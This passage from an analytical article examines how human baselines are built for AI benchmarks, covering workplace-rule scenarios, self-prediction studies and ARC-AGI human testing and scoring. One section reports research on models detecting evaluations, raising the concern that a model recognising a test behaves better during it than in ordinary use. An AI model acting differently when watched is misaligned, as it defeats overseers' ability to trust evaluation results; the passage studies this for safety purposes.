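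The evaluator then marks people and models against the same key. Assuming that experts would score about 90%, instead of testing people, can produce a large error. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) reports that people averaged 70.1% on questions that models had answered, against an expected human score of about 90%. The participants were unpaid and were not native English speakers, so their average does not represent people in general, but the estimate was about 20 points too high even for questions that required no role-play.

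### The same prompt, answered as oneself

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) used the second design to compare how people and models handle workplace rules that fit a situation badly. Each of its 1,200 scenarios has a business goal, a rule and a situation in which the two conflict. In one, a large customer will cancel its subscription unless the company adds a custom feature, which company policy forbids. The test-taker can comply with the rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision to a superior. The 200 basic scenarios come from hiring, customer support, advertising and finance, and each has a plain version and five versions with an added pressure. In the "personal incentive" version of the subscription example, keeping the customer earns the employee a bonus and makes promotion nearly certain.

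Seven crowdworkers answered each scenario, making 8,400 decisions in total. They were at least 23 years old and had work experience, and Kawarada and colleagues excluded responses from anyone who failed attention checks. The crowdworkers got the same instructions as the models, except that they pressed buttons instead of writing JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Because the instructions matched, as they also do in the ARC-AGI-3 games, differences in wording can't explain a gap between people and models.

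The prompt begins "You are an employee at a company", so everyone plays a role to some extent. The role is familiar to people with work experience, who can answer largely as themselves. This design would not fix the question about earlier conversations, because people would still answer it from their own memories.

The crowdworkers often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance, and here it was 0.11. Kawarada and colleagues therefore set no right answers, and they rejected a majority vote as a substitute. They compared how often people and models chose each action. If *p*ₐ is the share of people's decisions that went to action *a*, *q*ₐ is the model's share and *m*ₐ is the average of the two, then

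similarity = 1 − ½ Σₐ [*p*ₐ log₂(*p*ₐ/*m*ₐ) + *q*ₐ log₂(*q*ₐ/*m*ₐ)]

This is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when people and model never choose the same action.

In the plain scenarios, people followed the rule 71.8% of the time and broke it 10.9% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss followed it about as often as people did (65% to 71%). Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 mostly broke it, and GPT-4.1-mini escalated 79.8% of its decisions. When breaking the rule brought a personal reward, people broke it 20.1% of the time, while GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss did so in only 0.6% to 4.0% of cases.

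A model that complied in every plain scenario without considering the details would score 0.84 for similarity to the overall human shares. A model could also match those shares exactly while breaking the rule in different scenarios from people. A perfect score of 1 would mean only that the model resembles these crowdworkers. Refusing to break a rule for a bonus makes a model less similar to them, though many employers would prefer that it refuse. No real bonus was at stake, and Kawarada and colleagues accept that professionals facing real consequences might decide differently.

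### Judging the model's input from outside

People don't need to play a role to judge whether a conversation came from a test or from ordinary use, because the correct answer is the same for everyone. Safety researchers want to know how well models can tell the difference, because a model that recognizes a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources to measure how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites their results as an AUROC of up to 0.83 across nine models, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a random test transcript a higher score for looking like a test than a random transcript from ordinary use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect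 ranking gives 1.

Li and colleagues collected 746 newer transcripts and found AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89 for twelve models, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. The transcript's score was the share of that model's answers that pointed to a test. Questions that work well for one model can lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best set for each model from a pool of 20.

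These numbers compare models with each other. A comparable human baseline would need to give people equally flexible ways to answer. If a person gives one yes-or-no answer per transcript, their AUROC is the average of the share of tests they identify and the share of ordinary conversations they recognize as ordinary. Someone who identifies 90% of tests and wrongly flags 20% of ordinary conversations gets 0.85, even if they were much surer about some transcripts than others. With five questions or a rating scale, they could express those differences in confidence and might score higher.

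People and models also have to read the same transcripts. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested as a judge considered conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most similar to ordinary use, so a human panel that read more of those conversations would face a different test.

It is also unclear how close to 1 anyone could get. Real users sometimes paste exam questions into a chatbot, and the result may look exactly like a benchmark item. If a tenth of each kind of transcript were ambiguous like this, the best judge would have to guess on those and could expect 95% accuracy. The highest possible AUROC would still be 0.995, because only pairs in which both transcripts are ambiguous lower it.

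People who take this test know that some of the transcripts are tests, so their scores are comparable only with prompted awareness, which *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes as the ability to tell tests from ordinary use when asked. Models rarely bring the subject up themselves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models showed no stated awareness in more than 93.9% of samples, although their internal activity distinguished tests from ordinary use. For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a person rated 65 transcripts for signs that the model had noticed the test, but those ratings serve as a check on automated raters and do not measure how well people recognize tests.

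### When 100% needs no human test

An evaluator can justify a reference point of 100% without testing anyone if the test's design determines the correct answer and the model has enough information to infer it. Suppose an evaluator runs a model without any memory of earlier conversations, says so in the prompt, and asks whether it can recall last week's conversation. The model can infer from the prompt that the answer is no, so a human panel would show only how many people read the prompt carefully.

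The first condition can hold without the second. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model writes a sentence at a low or high sampling temperature and then judges which it was. The experimenters set the temperature, so they know the right answer, but either setting can produce the same sentence. If a particular sentence is three times as likely at the low setting, and both settings are equally common, the best guess from the text alone is right 75% of the time. A model might beat that figure if it could detect the setting in some other way, so the experiment also has other models judge the same sentences.

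Predictions of one's own random output fail the first condition, because the fact being predicted doesn't exist yet. Suppose a model continues a particular number sequence with an even number 80% of the time, and an evaluator asks it beforehand whether the next number will be even. The best answer is yes, which will be right 80% of the time. Complete self-knowledge would not improve that accuracy, because the number is sampled at random after the model answers, as with the biased coin.

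The same 80% can also be a floor. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that gives even numbers 80% of the time across a set of number sequences. Always predicting "even" then scores 80% without any understanding of particular sequences. If each sequence reliably produces the same number, a predictor that could identify the sequences that lead to odd numbers could score 100%. A good predictor can anticipate variation between prompts but not variation between repeated answers to the same prompt, so we have to know which kind is present to interpret a score of 80%.

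Binder and colleagues also describe a model that, when asked to name an animal, says cat 60% of the time, bear 30% and bat 10%. The second letter is therefore "a" 70% of the time, so predictions of that letter can be at most 70% accurate, and predictions of the whole word at most 60%. If the model predicts the letter by silently generating one random answer and reading off its second letter, it is right only 58% of the time, like someone trying to match the biased coin, even though it has simulated itself perfectly.

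Evaluators can avoid this by removing the randomness. For their main results, Binder and colleagues treat the model's temperature-zero answer as correct. Others ask for the whole distribution, so "70% a, 30% e" can be a fully correct answer. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) do this for ethical dilemmas in *Me, Myself, and π*. They average a model's choices over ten runs with long reasoning, then compare the result with the probabilities the same model gives when it must predict its choice immediately.

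If the randomness stays, the ceiling has to be estimated from repeated calls, because with only one call per prompt, every prompt looks perfectly consistent and the ceiling looks like 100%. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) sets out how to do this. It suggests increasing both the number of prompts and the number of repeats per prompt in proportion to the square root of the total number of calls. Four times as many calls would then mean twice as many prompts, each repeated twice as often.

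A low score is hard to interpret without repeats. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 sensitive requests, then gave them the requests in a fresh conversation. The predictions were 80% to 96% accurate overall, but only 56% to 79% accurate on requests that a model refused in some wordings and accepted in others.

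Each request had three wordings. If a model refuses one of the three, a predictor who gives the same answer for all of them is right at most 67% of the time. The two Claude models scored 75% to 79% on such requests, which suggests that their predictions took some account of the wording, though there were few requests. Gondil varied the wording instead of repeating the same prompt, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error came from unavoidable randomness and how much from poor self-knowledge.

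### Do models predict themselves better than outsiders do?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests how well twelve model configurations predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, with an unusually full set of reference points. One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. The model predicts each rate, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

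Measured rates contain chance variation, so even a perfect predictor's correlation with them would be below 1. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the measurements add random error of the same size. Predictions that matched every true rate would then have a correlation of √(100/200), or 0.71, with the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this ceiling for each model on each evaluation and excluded cases with too little reliable variation to predict.

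| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation | Median share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| The model, same questions, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Other models' predictions of themselves, averaged | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 | 0.69 |

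The correlation of 0.24 between models' descriptions of themselves and their behaviour is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' answers about AI agents in general matched their behaviour just as well, and that other models' descriptions of themselves matched it even better. Given a description of the pushback test, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time on every subject. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe AI assistants in general, with a bias in their own favour.

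Earlier results seem to contradict this. Binder and colleagues finetuned Llama 70B to predict properties of its own short answers, such as the second letter, and finetuned GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. When the roles were swapped, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama. Naphade and colleagues, who did no finetuning for this comparison, also found that models on average predicted themselves better than other models did.

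The difference may lie in what the models had to predict. The second letter of a short answer depends only on that answer, which a model could work out internally before replying. A tendency to give in under pushback is a rate over many conversations, so no single calculation inside the model produces it. Consistent with this explanation, Binder and colleagues' models could not predict the length of their responses or the sentiment of a film review they would write. In predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's challenge, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

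A person playing the model in such an experiment is, like GPT-4o, an outsider predicting another system's behavior. A model that beats this person may know something about itself or may just know more about language models. The question about AI agents in general helps distinguish between these explanations.

### Objections to role-play

When people answer a benchmark in the model's role, their scores depend on their acting ability and knowledge of language models as well as on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Needing this knowledge is less of a problem than it seems, because models appear to answer many questions about themselves from the same general knowledge, so an expert's score shows how well someone can do with it. It becomes a problem when researchers present a lay panel's low score as the human level.

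Asking people what a model in this situation would answer, instead of having them speak as "I", can reduce the acting. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, when models predicted their own harmful behaviour from a description, their estimates were 15 percentage points lower than for an AI agent in general. Asking about a general agent removed much of this flattery without reducing the models' accuracy. People playing a model might flatter it in a similar way. With the third-person wording, people judge the model from outside, which is acceptable if the goal is to find out whether the questions are answerable.

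A participant who has followed the briefing for 30 questions may also slip out of the role and answer the next one from their own memory. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) describes the opposite slip, in which a model stops playing a human. When OpenAI models were asked to pretend not to be AI while filling in personality questionnaires, GPT-3 kept this up for two or three items before it went back to stating that it was a language model.

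The evaluator can count slips, where participants answer about themselves instead of the model, by asking them afterwards about each wrong answer. If a person gets 44 of 50 questions right and five of the six errors are slips, the raw score is 88%, and the score on the other 45 questions is 98%. The evaluator should publish both, but shouldn't adjust the model's score in the same way. A person who claims to remember yesterday's conversation has forgotten the instruction to answer as the model, while a model that claims this is wrong about itself, which is the error the benchmark is meant to detect.

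The people most qualified to answer in the model's role are often those who wrote the questions. They know the answer key, so their scores can't serve as a human baseline, and the evaluator needs experts who didn't help write the questions. Even the writers' colleagues may share their unstated assumptions. For example, a writer who wrongly believes that the model has no access to earlier conversations will write a wrong key and then give the same wrong answer in the model's role. An outside expert who works only from the briefing could expose the mistake.

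## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: tasks called solvable because two people solved them

The ARC-AGI puzzles need no role-play, because the right answer is the same for people and models. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set in 2019 to test how well people and programs solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, now runs the benchmark and a yearly competition. It released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025.

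Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five, in which the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. In one ARC-AGI-2 task, rectangles with holes serve as a legend, so a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours, and an answer counts only if the size and every cell are right. The test-taker gets two attempts at each test input. The tasks require no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and objects.

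### Two testers and 1,729 crowdworkers

Before ARC-AGI-2, the main evidence that people could solve the hidden tasks came from two testers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1's 100 private evaluation tasks and together solved all of them, which makes the panel union 100%. One tester missed three tasks and the other missed two, with none in common. Only 95 tasks therefore had two solvers, so the set would have failed the two-solver rule that ARC Prize later adopted.

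These two people were probably not typical. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) associates scores above 97% with people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution".

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) measured average human performance by testing 1,729 crowdworkers on ARC-AGI-1's 800 public tasks, half from the training set and half from the harder public evaluation set. Most participants got five random tasks, and an average of 10 to 12 people tried each task. Participants earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly chosen task and described the solution adequately. Average accuracy was 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set.

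Those averages allow three attempts per task, and participants learned after each attempt whether it was right. Within two attempts, the number models get, people averaged 72.6% and 60.2%. About a quarter of participants in the evaluation experiment left before finishing. Counting every task they skipped as failed would lower the three-attempt average from 64.2% to 55.9%, and counting them all as solved would raise it to 68.9%. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic.

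Participants must also have differed a lot in ability or effort, which the average doesn't show. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance of solving a random evaluation task, about 11% of participants would solve all five of their tasks and fewer than 1% would solve none. In fact, 33.8% solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none. Some participants left after one or two tasks, which makes both outcomes more likely, but that can't explain the whole gap.

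Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person. LeGris and colleagues treat this as evidence of competence, meaning what people can do. They treat the average scores as evidence of performance, which depends on pay, time pressure and recruitment. The ten unsolved tasks may be solvable too, since only about ten people tried each.

In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 with a very large computing budget. Chollet and colleagues say that it surpassed "the nominal human baseline". Its score was far above the average crowdworker's but well below those of both original testers, so whether it had passed the human level depended on which score was used as the baseline.

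### How ARC Prize tested the ARC-AGI-2 tasks

ARC Prize wanted better human data for ARC-AGI-2, so it ran its own study between November 2024 and May 2025. It recruited 407 members of the public, who worked individually on computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each task they solved.

Some tasks have more than one test input, so Chollet and colleagues count results by test pair (a test input and its correct output). Participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs, and 8,277 of those attempts (62%) succeeded. Viewing a pair for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. Many of these pairs belonged to candidate tasks that ARC Prize later dropped.

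A candidate task passed the filter if at least two participants solved one or more of its test pairs within two attempts. This is looser than the scoring rule, which requires a test-taker to get all of a task's test inputs right, according to ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the notes published with the task files. If a task has two test pairs, and two participants solve the easier one while nobody solves the other, the task passes even though no participant has solved it by the rule that applies to models. About a third of the tested tasks had more than one pair, so this could have happened, but the published totals don't show whether it did.

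### Why 100% is not anyone's score

ARC Prize (2025) listed "Human panel (at least 2 humans)" at 100% on ARC-AGI-2 in the table that accompanied the launch, above rows for individual AI systems. The panel scored 100% because ARC Prize had removed every task that fewer than two people solved. If people had been much worse at the puzzles, ARC Prize would have removed more tasks and the panel's score would still have been 100%.

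The leaderboard scores models on the semi-private set, 120 unpublished tasks that ARC Prize has to send to AI companies' servers when it tests their models. The average participant attempted 33 test pairs from the pool of 1,848, so it is very unlikely that anyone in the study saw all 120 tasks. When Chollet and colleagues write that "two independent human testers completed every task" in the evaluation sets, they are probably restating the two-solver rule, not saying that the same two people completed every task, because they refer there to a chart of how many participants solved each pair.

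The same table gives the human panel 98% on ARC-AGI-1, but it isn't clear what that figure measures. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, interprets it as the score of the better of the two original testers. According to a note under the table, however, the ARC-AGI-1 panel was tested on the public evaluation set, which those two did not take. In the H-ARC study, 97.8% of the tasks in that set were solved by at least one crowdworker within two attempts, and this also rounds to 98%. The figure is therefore either one person's score on one set of tasks or the share of another set solved by at least one of hundreds of people, and neither matches the label "at least 2 humans".

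ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 to be harder than ARC-AGI-1, although the human baselines, 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2, make the newer benchmark look slightly easier for people. Chollet and colleagues write that people could often solve the older tasks almost instantly, while every new one takes some deliberate thought.

### Five averages for the same benchmark

Below the panel's 100%, the launch table lists an average human score of 60%. At least four other averages for ARC-AGI-2 are in circulation.

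| Average | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 60% | The "human panel (average)" at launch, apparently on the semi-private set |
| 62% | All attempts at all candidate test pairs, including those in dropped tasks |
| 66% | Attempts at test pairs, apparently only in tasks that stayed in |
| 75% | The success rate on each task, averaged over tasks |
| At most 53% | An outside estimate for the semi-private set |

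Other organisations tend to repeat the 60%. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives it as the average human score in its description of the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-2*. ARC Prize published the 60% in March 2025, before testing had finished, so it may be an early version of the 62%. The 66% appears in the paper by Chollet and colleagues and in the notes to the task files, where ARC Prize gives it as the average on the 120 public evaluation tasks. Since ARC Prize matched the public and hidden sets so that human accuracy on them differs by at most one percentage point, the 60% and the 66% can't both be the same kind of score.

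The 75% is higher than the 66% because it gives every task equal weight, no matter how many people tried it. Suppose two people try an easy task and both solve it, while ten people try a hard one and five solve it. In this hypothetical case, the two success rates, 100% and 50%, average 75%, but only seven of the twelve attempts succeeded, which is 58%. The set of tasks matters too. The LessWrong post argues that the 75% mostly reflects the public training set, which is larger and easier than the evaluation sets.

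The post's own estimate starts from the chart of solvers, which shows an average of about 4.8 solvers per semi-private test pair. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a post that accompanied the first version of the paper, reports that about 9 to 10 people attempted each task. Dividing 4.8 by those numbers gives an estimate of 48% to 53%.

That estimate is probably too low. The chart counts people who solved a test pair, so the right divisor is the number who attempted a pair. Dividing 13,405 attempts by 1,848 pairs gives 7.3. Dividing by the 1,417 candidate tasks instead gives 9.5, which suggests that "9 to 10 participants" is the number of attempts at all of a task's pairs combined. With 7.3 people per pair, 4.8 solvers would be 66%, the same as ARC Prize's figure for the public evaluation set. This assumes that the semi-private pairs had as many testers as the other candidate pairs, which the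 totals can't confirm.

The figures are easy to mix up. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmark, says in its abstract that people "maintain near-perfect accuracy across all versions" and lists human performance as 100% in a table. Elsewhere it reports that individuals average 60% and that about 75% of those who attempted a task solved it. It also puts the average crowdworker at 77% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, but LeGris and colleagues measured 64.2% on that set, and 77% is close to the result for the training set.

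### Hard tasks that pass by chance

The two-solver rule lets in some tasks that very few people can do. Suppose a share *p* of the population would solve a task, and *n* randomly chosen people try it. The task fails if nobody solves it or if exactly one person does, so

probability of passing = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)

With *p* = 1/9 and nine testers, there is a 35% chance that nobody solves a task and a 39% chance that exactly one person does. At least two people would solve the remaining 26% of such tasks, which would therefore count as solvable by people even though eight out of nine people fail them.

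Chollet and colleagues report that between 2 and 10 people attempted each task, so the requirement that two people solve a task was much stricter for some tasks than for others.

| Share of people who would solve the task | 2 testers | 7 testers | 9 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 | 1% | 18% | 26% |
| 30% | 9% | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 94% | 98% |

The filter also makes hard tasks look easier than they are, because ARC Prize used the same attempts to choose the tasks and to measure human performance on them. Among tasks with *p* = 1/9 that pass with nine testers, the average number of solvers is 2.3, for an apparent success rate of 26%. A new group of nine people would average one solver, or 11%. The distortion is negligible for tasks that half the population can solve, because nearly all of them pass anyway. Any average over the retained tasks is still somewhat too high, and the size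 of the error depends on how many very hard tasks passed. Testing new people on the retained tasks and reporting only their results would remove the bias.

We can roughly estimate how many did. The LessWrong post counts more than 300 candidate tasks in the chart as solved by fewer than two people. If each of these tasks had nine testers, and each tester had a 1 in 9 chance of solving it, ARC Prize would have started with about 400 such tasks, and about 100 would have passed because at least two testers solved them. If the dropped tasks were instead faulty or impossible, none like them would have passed. ARC Prize describes the dropped tasks as "too challenging".

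The retained tasks are still almost certainly solvable. Even a 3 × 3 grid can be filled with ten colours in a billion ways, so two people are very unlikely to both draw the correct grid without finding the rule.

### Hard or ambiguous?

If the true average is between 50% and 66%, many people failed puzzles that ARC Prize calls easy for humans. The LessWrong post gives two possible explanations. The tasks might be well defined but hard, so that solving one depends on happening to have the right idea. Or some tasks might have two or three rules that fit the examples equally well, so choosing the one in the answer key takes luck. The post describes the first as more likely, partly because so many candidate tasks failed to get two solvers.

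Ambiguity would lower the highest score models could reach, but difficulty alone would not. The post suggests that even an ideal solver would average 50% or less on ambiguous tasks, and that a benchmark of only such tasks would be saturated at about the human average.

That calculation leaves out the second guess. Suppose *k* answers fit the examples equally well and the answer key accepts only one. An ideal solver who sees all *k* and submits two succeeds with probability 2/*k*, which is 100% for two answers, 67% for three and 50% for four. ARC Prize allows two guesses partly because "certain tasks have explicit ambiguity", and says the second guess also helps with unintended ambiguity and mistakes. A task with two good answers does not lower the ceiling, but it can still lower people's scores because many will think of only one.

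In H-ARC, a second attempt raised average accuracy on the evaluation set from 47.8% to 60.2%. Participants may have improved by switching to another rule that fitted the examples, by correcting slips in their drawing, or both.

The way ARC Prize paid participants could also have lowered their scores. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so it often made sense to give up on a hard one. Spending ten more minutes on a puzzle for an even chance of solving it would earn $2.50 on average. At the median pace of 2.3 minutes per pair and a 62% success rate, ten minutes on new puzzles would earn about $13. Any view longer than five seconds counted as an attempt, so a puzzle that someone looked at briefly and skipped counted as a failure.

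There is some evidence against widespread skipping. Chollet and colleagues observed that most participants went through the tasks in order, as instructed, and only occasionally returned to an earlier one. The median time was 2.3 minutes for all attempts and 2.2 minutes for successful ones, so the typical failure took at least as long as the typical success. Still, people may have given up after three minutes on tasks they would have solved in ten. The H-ARC participants, who had no such reason to hurry, spent an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the older and easier benchmark, although they may have spent some of that time describing their solutions.

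### What later model scores rule out

In May 2025, no model scored above 5% on ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues list 54.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and, by February 2026, 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. GPT-5.2 Pro's score is just above the lowest of the five estimates of the human average, and Gemini 3 Deep Think's is above all five. A verified score of 92.5% followed in July 2026, and in September OpenAI reported 95.0% in a table of its own results.

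On 120 tasks, 92.5% corresponds to 111 solved and 95.0% to 114. Scores this high limit how many tasks can be ambiguous. If a share *a* of the tasks had three equally good answers and the rest had one, the ceiling with two guesses would be 1 − *a*/3. A ceiling of at least 92.5% would then mean that *a* is at most 22.5%, and a ceiling of at least 95.0% that it is at most 15%. With four good answers per ambiguous task, the limits are 15% and 10%. These limits are approximate because a model could score slightly above the ceiling through lucky guesses. Ambiguity of this kind can't be the main reason that people scored between 50% and 66%.

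Tasks with two good answers are different, because a solver can submit both in its two guesses. On such tasks, an ideal solver with no other clue would be right on the first guess only half the time, but nearly always within two guesses. To detect these tasks, we would need to know how often strong models are right on the first guess.

The LessWrong post's author had not expected a score as high as 85% and predicted that none would ever exceed 95%. OpenAI's figure is 95%, which is consistent with that prediction. If the last six tasks have wrong or unguessable answers, the ceiling is about 95%, but they may just be the hardest ones.

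High scores are weaker evidence if models have trained on similar puzzles. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues argue that models have done so for both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. Their prompt to Gemini 3 Deep Think contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or any colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. They infer that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. This could help the model even if it had not memorized the hidden tasks, because the public tasks are similar enough. They could not measure how much this raises scores.

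A model trained on many ARC puzzles may also have learned what kinds of rules their authors prefer. It could then choose the intended answer when the examples allow several, and score higher than an ideal solver who had only the examples. So the scores show that a test-taker can predict the answer key, but not that every task has only one reasonable answer.

People in ARC Prize's study had only a short tutorial, while a model may have trained on the 1,000 public training tasks and many artificial variants. Scores of 92.5% and 95.0% are well above what newcomers average in a 90-minute session. It is still unclear how they compare with what a practised person would score. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the older puzzles, which suggests that some people could do much better than the average.

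## ARC-AGI-3: human action counts as the 100% mark

ARC Prize released its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small video games instead of static puzzles. As with ARC-AGI-2, a game qualified only if at least two people solved it. ARC Prize also scores models against the number of moves people needed, so a model gets 100% for playing about as efficiently as a typical person who solved the game.

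The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move at a time by pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line. The player has to work out that the goal is to cover every yellow target. The third level adds a mirror line that the player can move.

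The first level of each game is easy by design, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are for the yearly competition. ARC Prize made the private games harder than the public ones for both people and models.

### People playing for the first time

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, without mentioning AI. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Its blog post *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, and neither source explains the difference.

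Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants played about nine games. They received $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt per game, during which they could restart the current level but not return to a completed one. Staff prompted them to stop after 20 minutes on a game and ended the attempt after 30.

Two rules in the paper probably make human performance look somewhat better. An attempt counted only if it had more than 30 actions, so a person who gave up sooner did not count as failing. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, an attempt could count as a failure after five seconds of viewing. ARC Prize also excluded sessions in which participants rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones, because it thought these participants had misunderstood the payment scheme.

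According to the blog post, people and models "received identical information". Both got the same list of available actions and the same short prompt, which says this is a game and the goal is to win. But people saw a coloured picture, while models in the official test get the grid as text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that models aren't told how ARC Prize will score them. People also had little reason to save moves, since their bonus depended only on solving the game. Still, the paper mentions that some restarted a level after working it out so they could finish it more efficiently.

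### From moves to a score

The scoring method is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they took, and uses the upper median as the human baseline. That is the third-ranked person out of four or five, and the fourth out of six. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can do any amount of reasoning between moves without adding to its count.

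If *h* is the baseline's number of actions and *a* is the model's, then

level score = (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A level the model doesn't complete scores 0. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

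Suppose a model completes a game with five levels (the real public games have six to ten).

| Level and weight | Baseline actions | Model's actions | *h*/*a* | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 1.25 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 5 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 | 36% |

The weighted sum is 0.25 + 2 + 3.45 + 2.56 + 1.80 = 10.06, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 67.1%. The model solved the whole game in 214 actions, about a third more than the baseline of 160. If it had not completed level 5, it would have scored 55.1%.

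The formula printed in the paper instead limits the ratio *h*/*a* to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 132%, and the game in the example would score 70.5%. But the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum for a level, and ARC Prize's scoring documentation says a model can receive "at most 1.15". The printed formula therefore seems to have the square in the wrong place.

The blog post is not quite right that a score of 100% means a model matched the baseline on every level of every game. Under either version, a very efficient level can make up for a weaker one. A model that scores 115% on levels 1 to 4 of a five-level game needs only 70% on level 5 to reach 100% for the game, so it can take about a fifth more actions than the baseline on that level. With the printed formula, it could take two-thirds more. A score of 100% still guarantees that the model completed every level,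 since missing the last of five limits the game score to 66.7%.

### "100% solvable" and a score of 100%

When ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, it means every game passed the two-solver rule. ARC Prize dropped or revised the games that failed, so the figure reflects the same selection effect as the 100% on ARC-AGI-2.

The blog post lists how many people tried and solved each of the 25 public games. In total, 145 of 342 plays succeeded (42%). One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the plays but only 15 of the solves. Weighting each game equally gives an average success rate of 45%. All ten players solved the easiest game, while only two of 14 solved bp35 and two of 12 solved sp80. The success rate on the private games may be lower, because they are harder.

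Unlike RHAE, these percentages give no credit for a partly completed game. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The human baseline scores 100% by definition, but most individuals score less because they fail some levels. People who complete a level can also average less than 100% on it. If half of them take 20% fewer actions than the baseline and half take 50% more, their scores are 115% and 44%, which average 80%.

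People often confuse these figures. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto contrasted a model's 7.8% score with the claim that "humans reliably score >90%", which is nearly twice OpenAI's estimate of 48%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at launch that people and machines "aren't measured on the same scale". The best model then scored 0.37%, compared with a human figure of 100%. Using 48% for people would have halved the gap in percentage points, but the models would still have been far behind.

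On later levels, the baseline also comes from a more select group, because only people who complete a level are ranked on it. Two of 14 people completed the ninth and last level of bp35. The baseline is the upper median, which for two people is the slower result, so one person's play sets the mark for the level with the most weight.

### Why ARC Prize made the baseline easier

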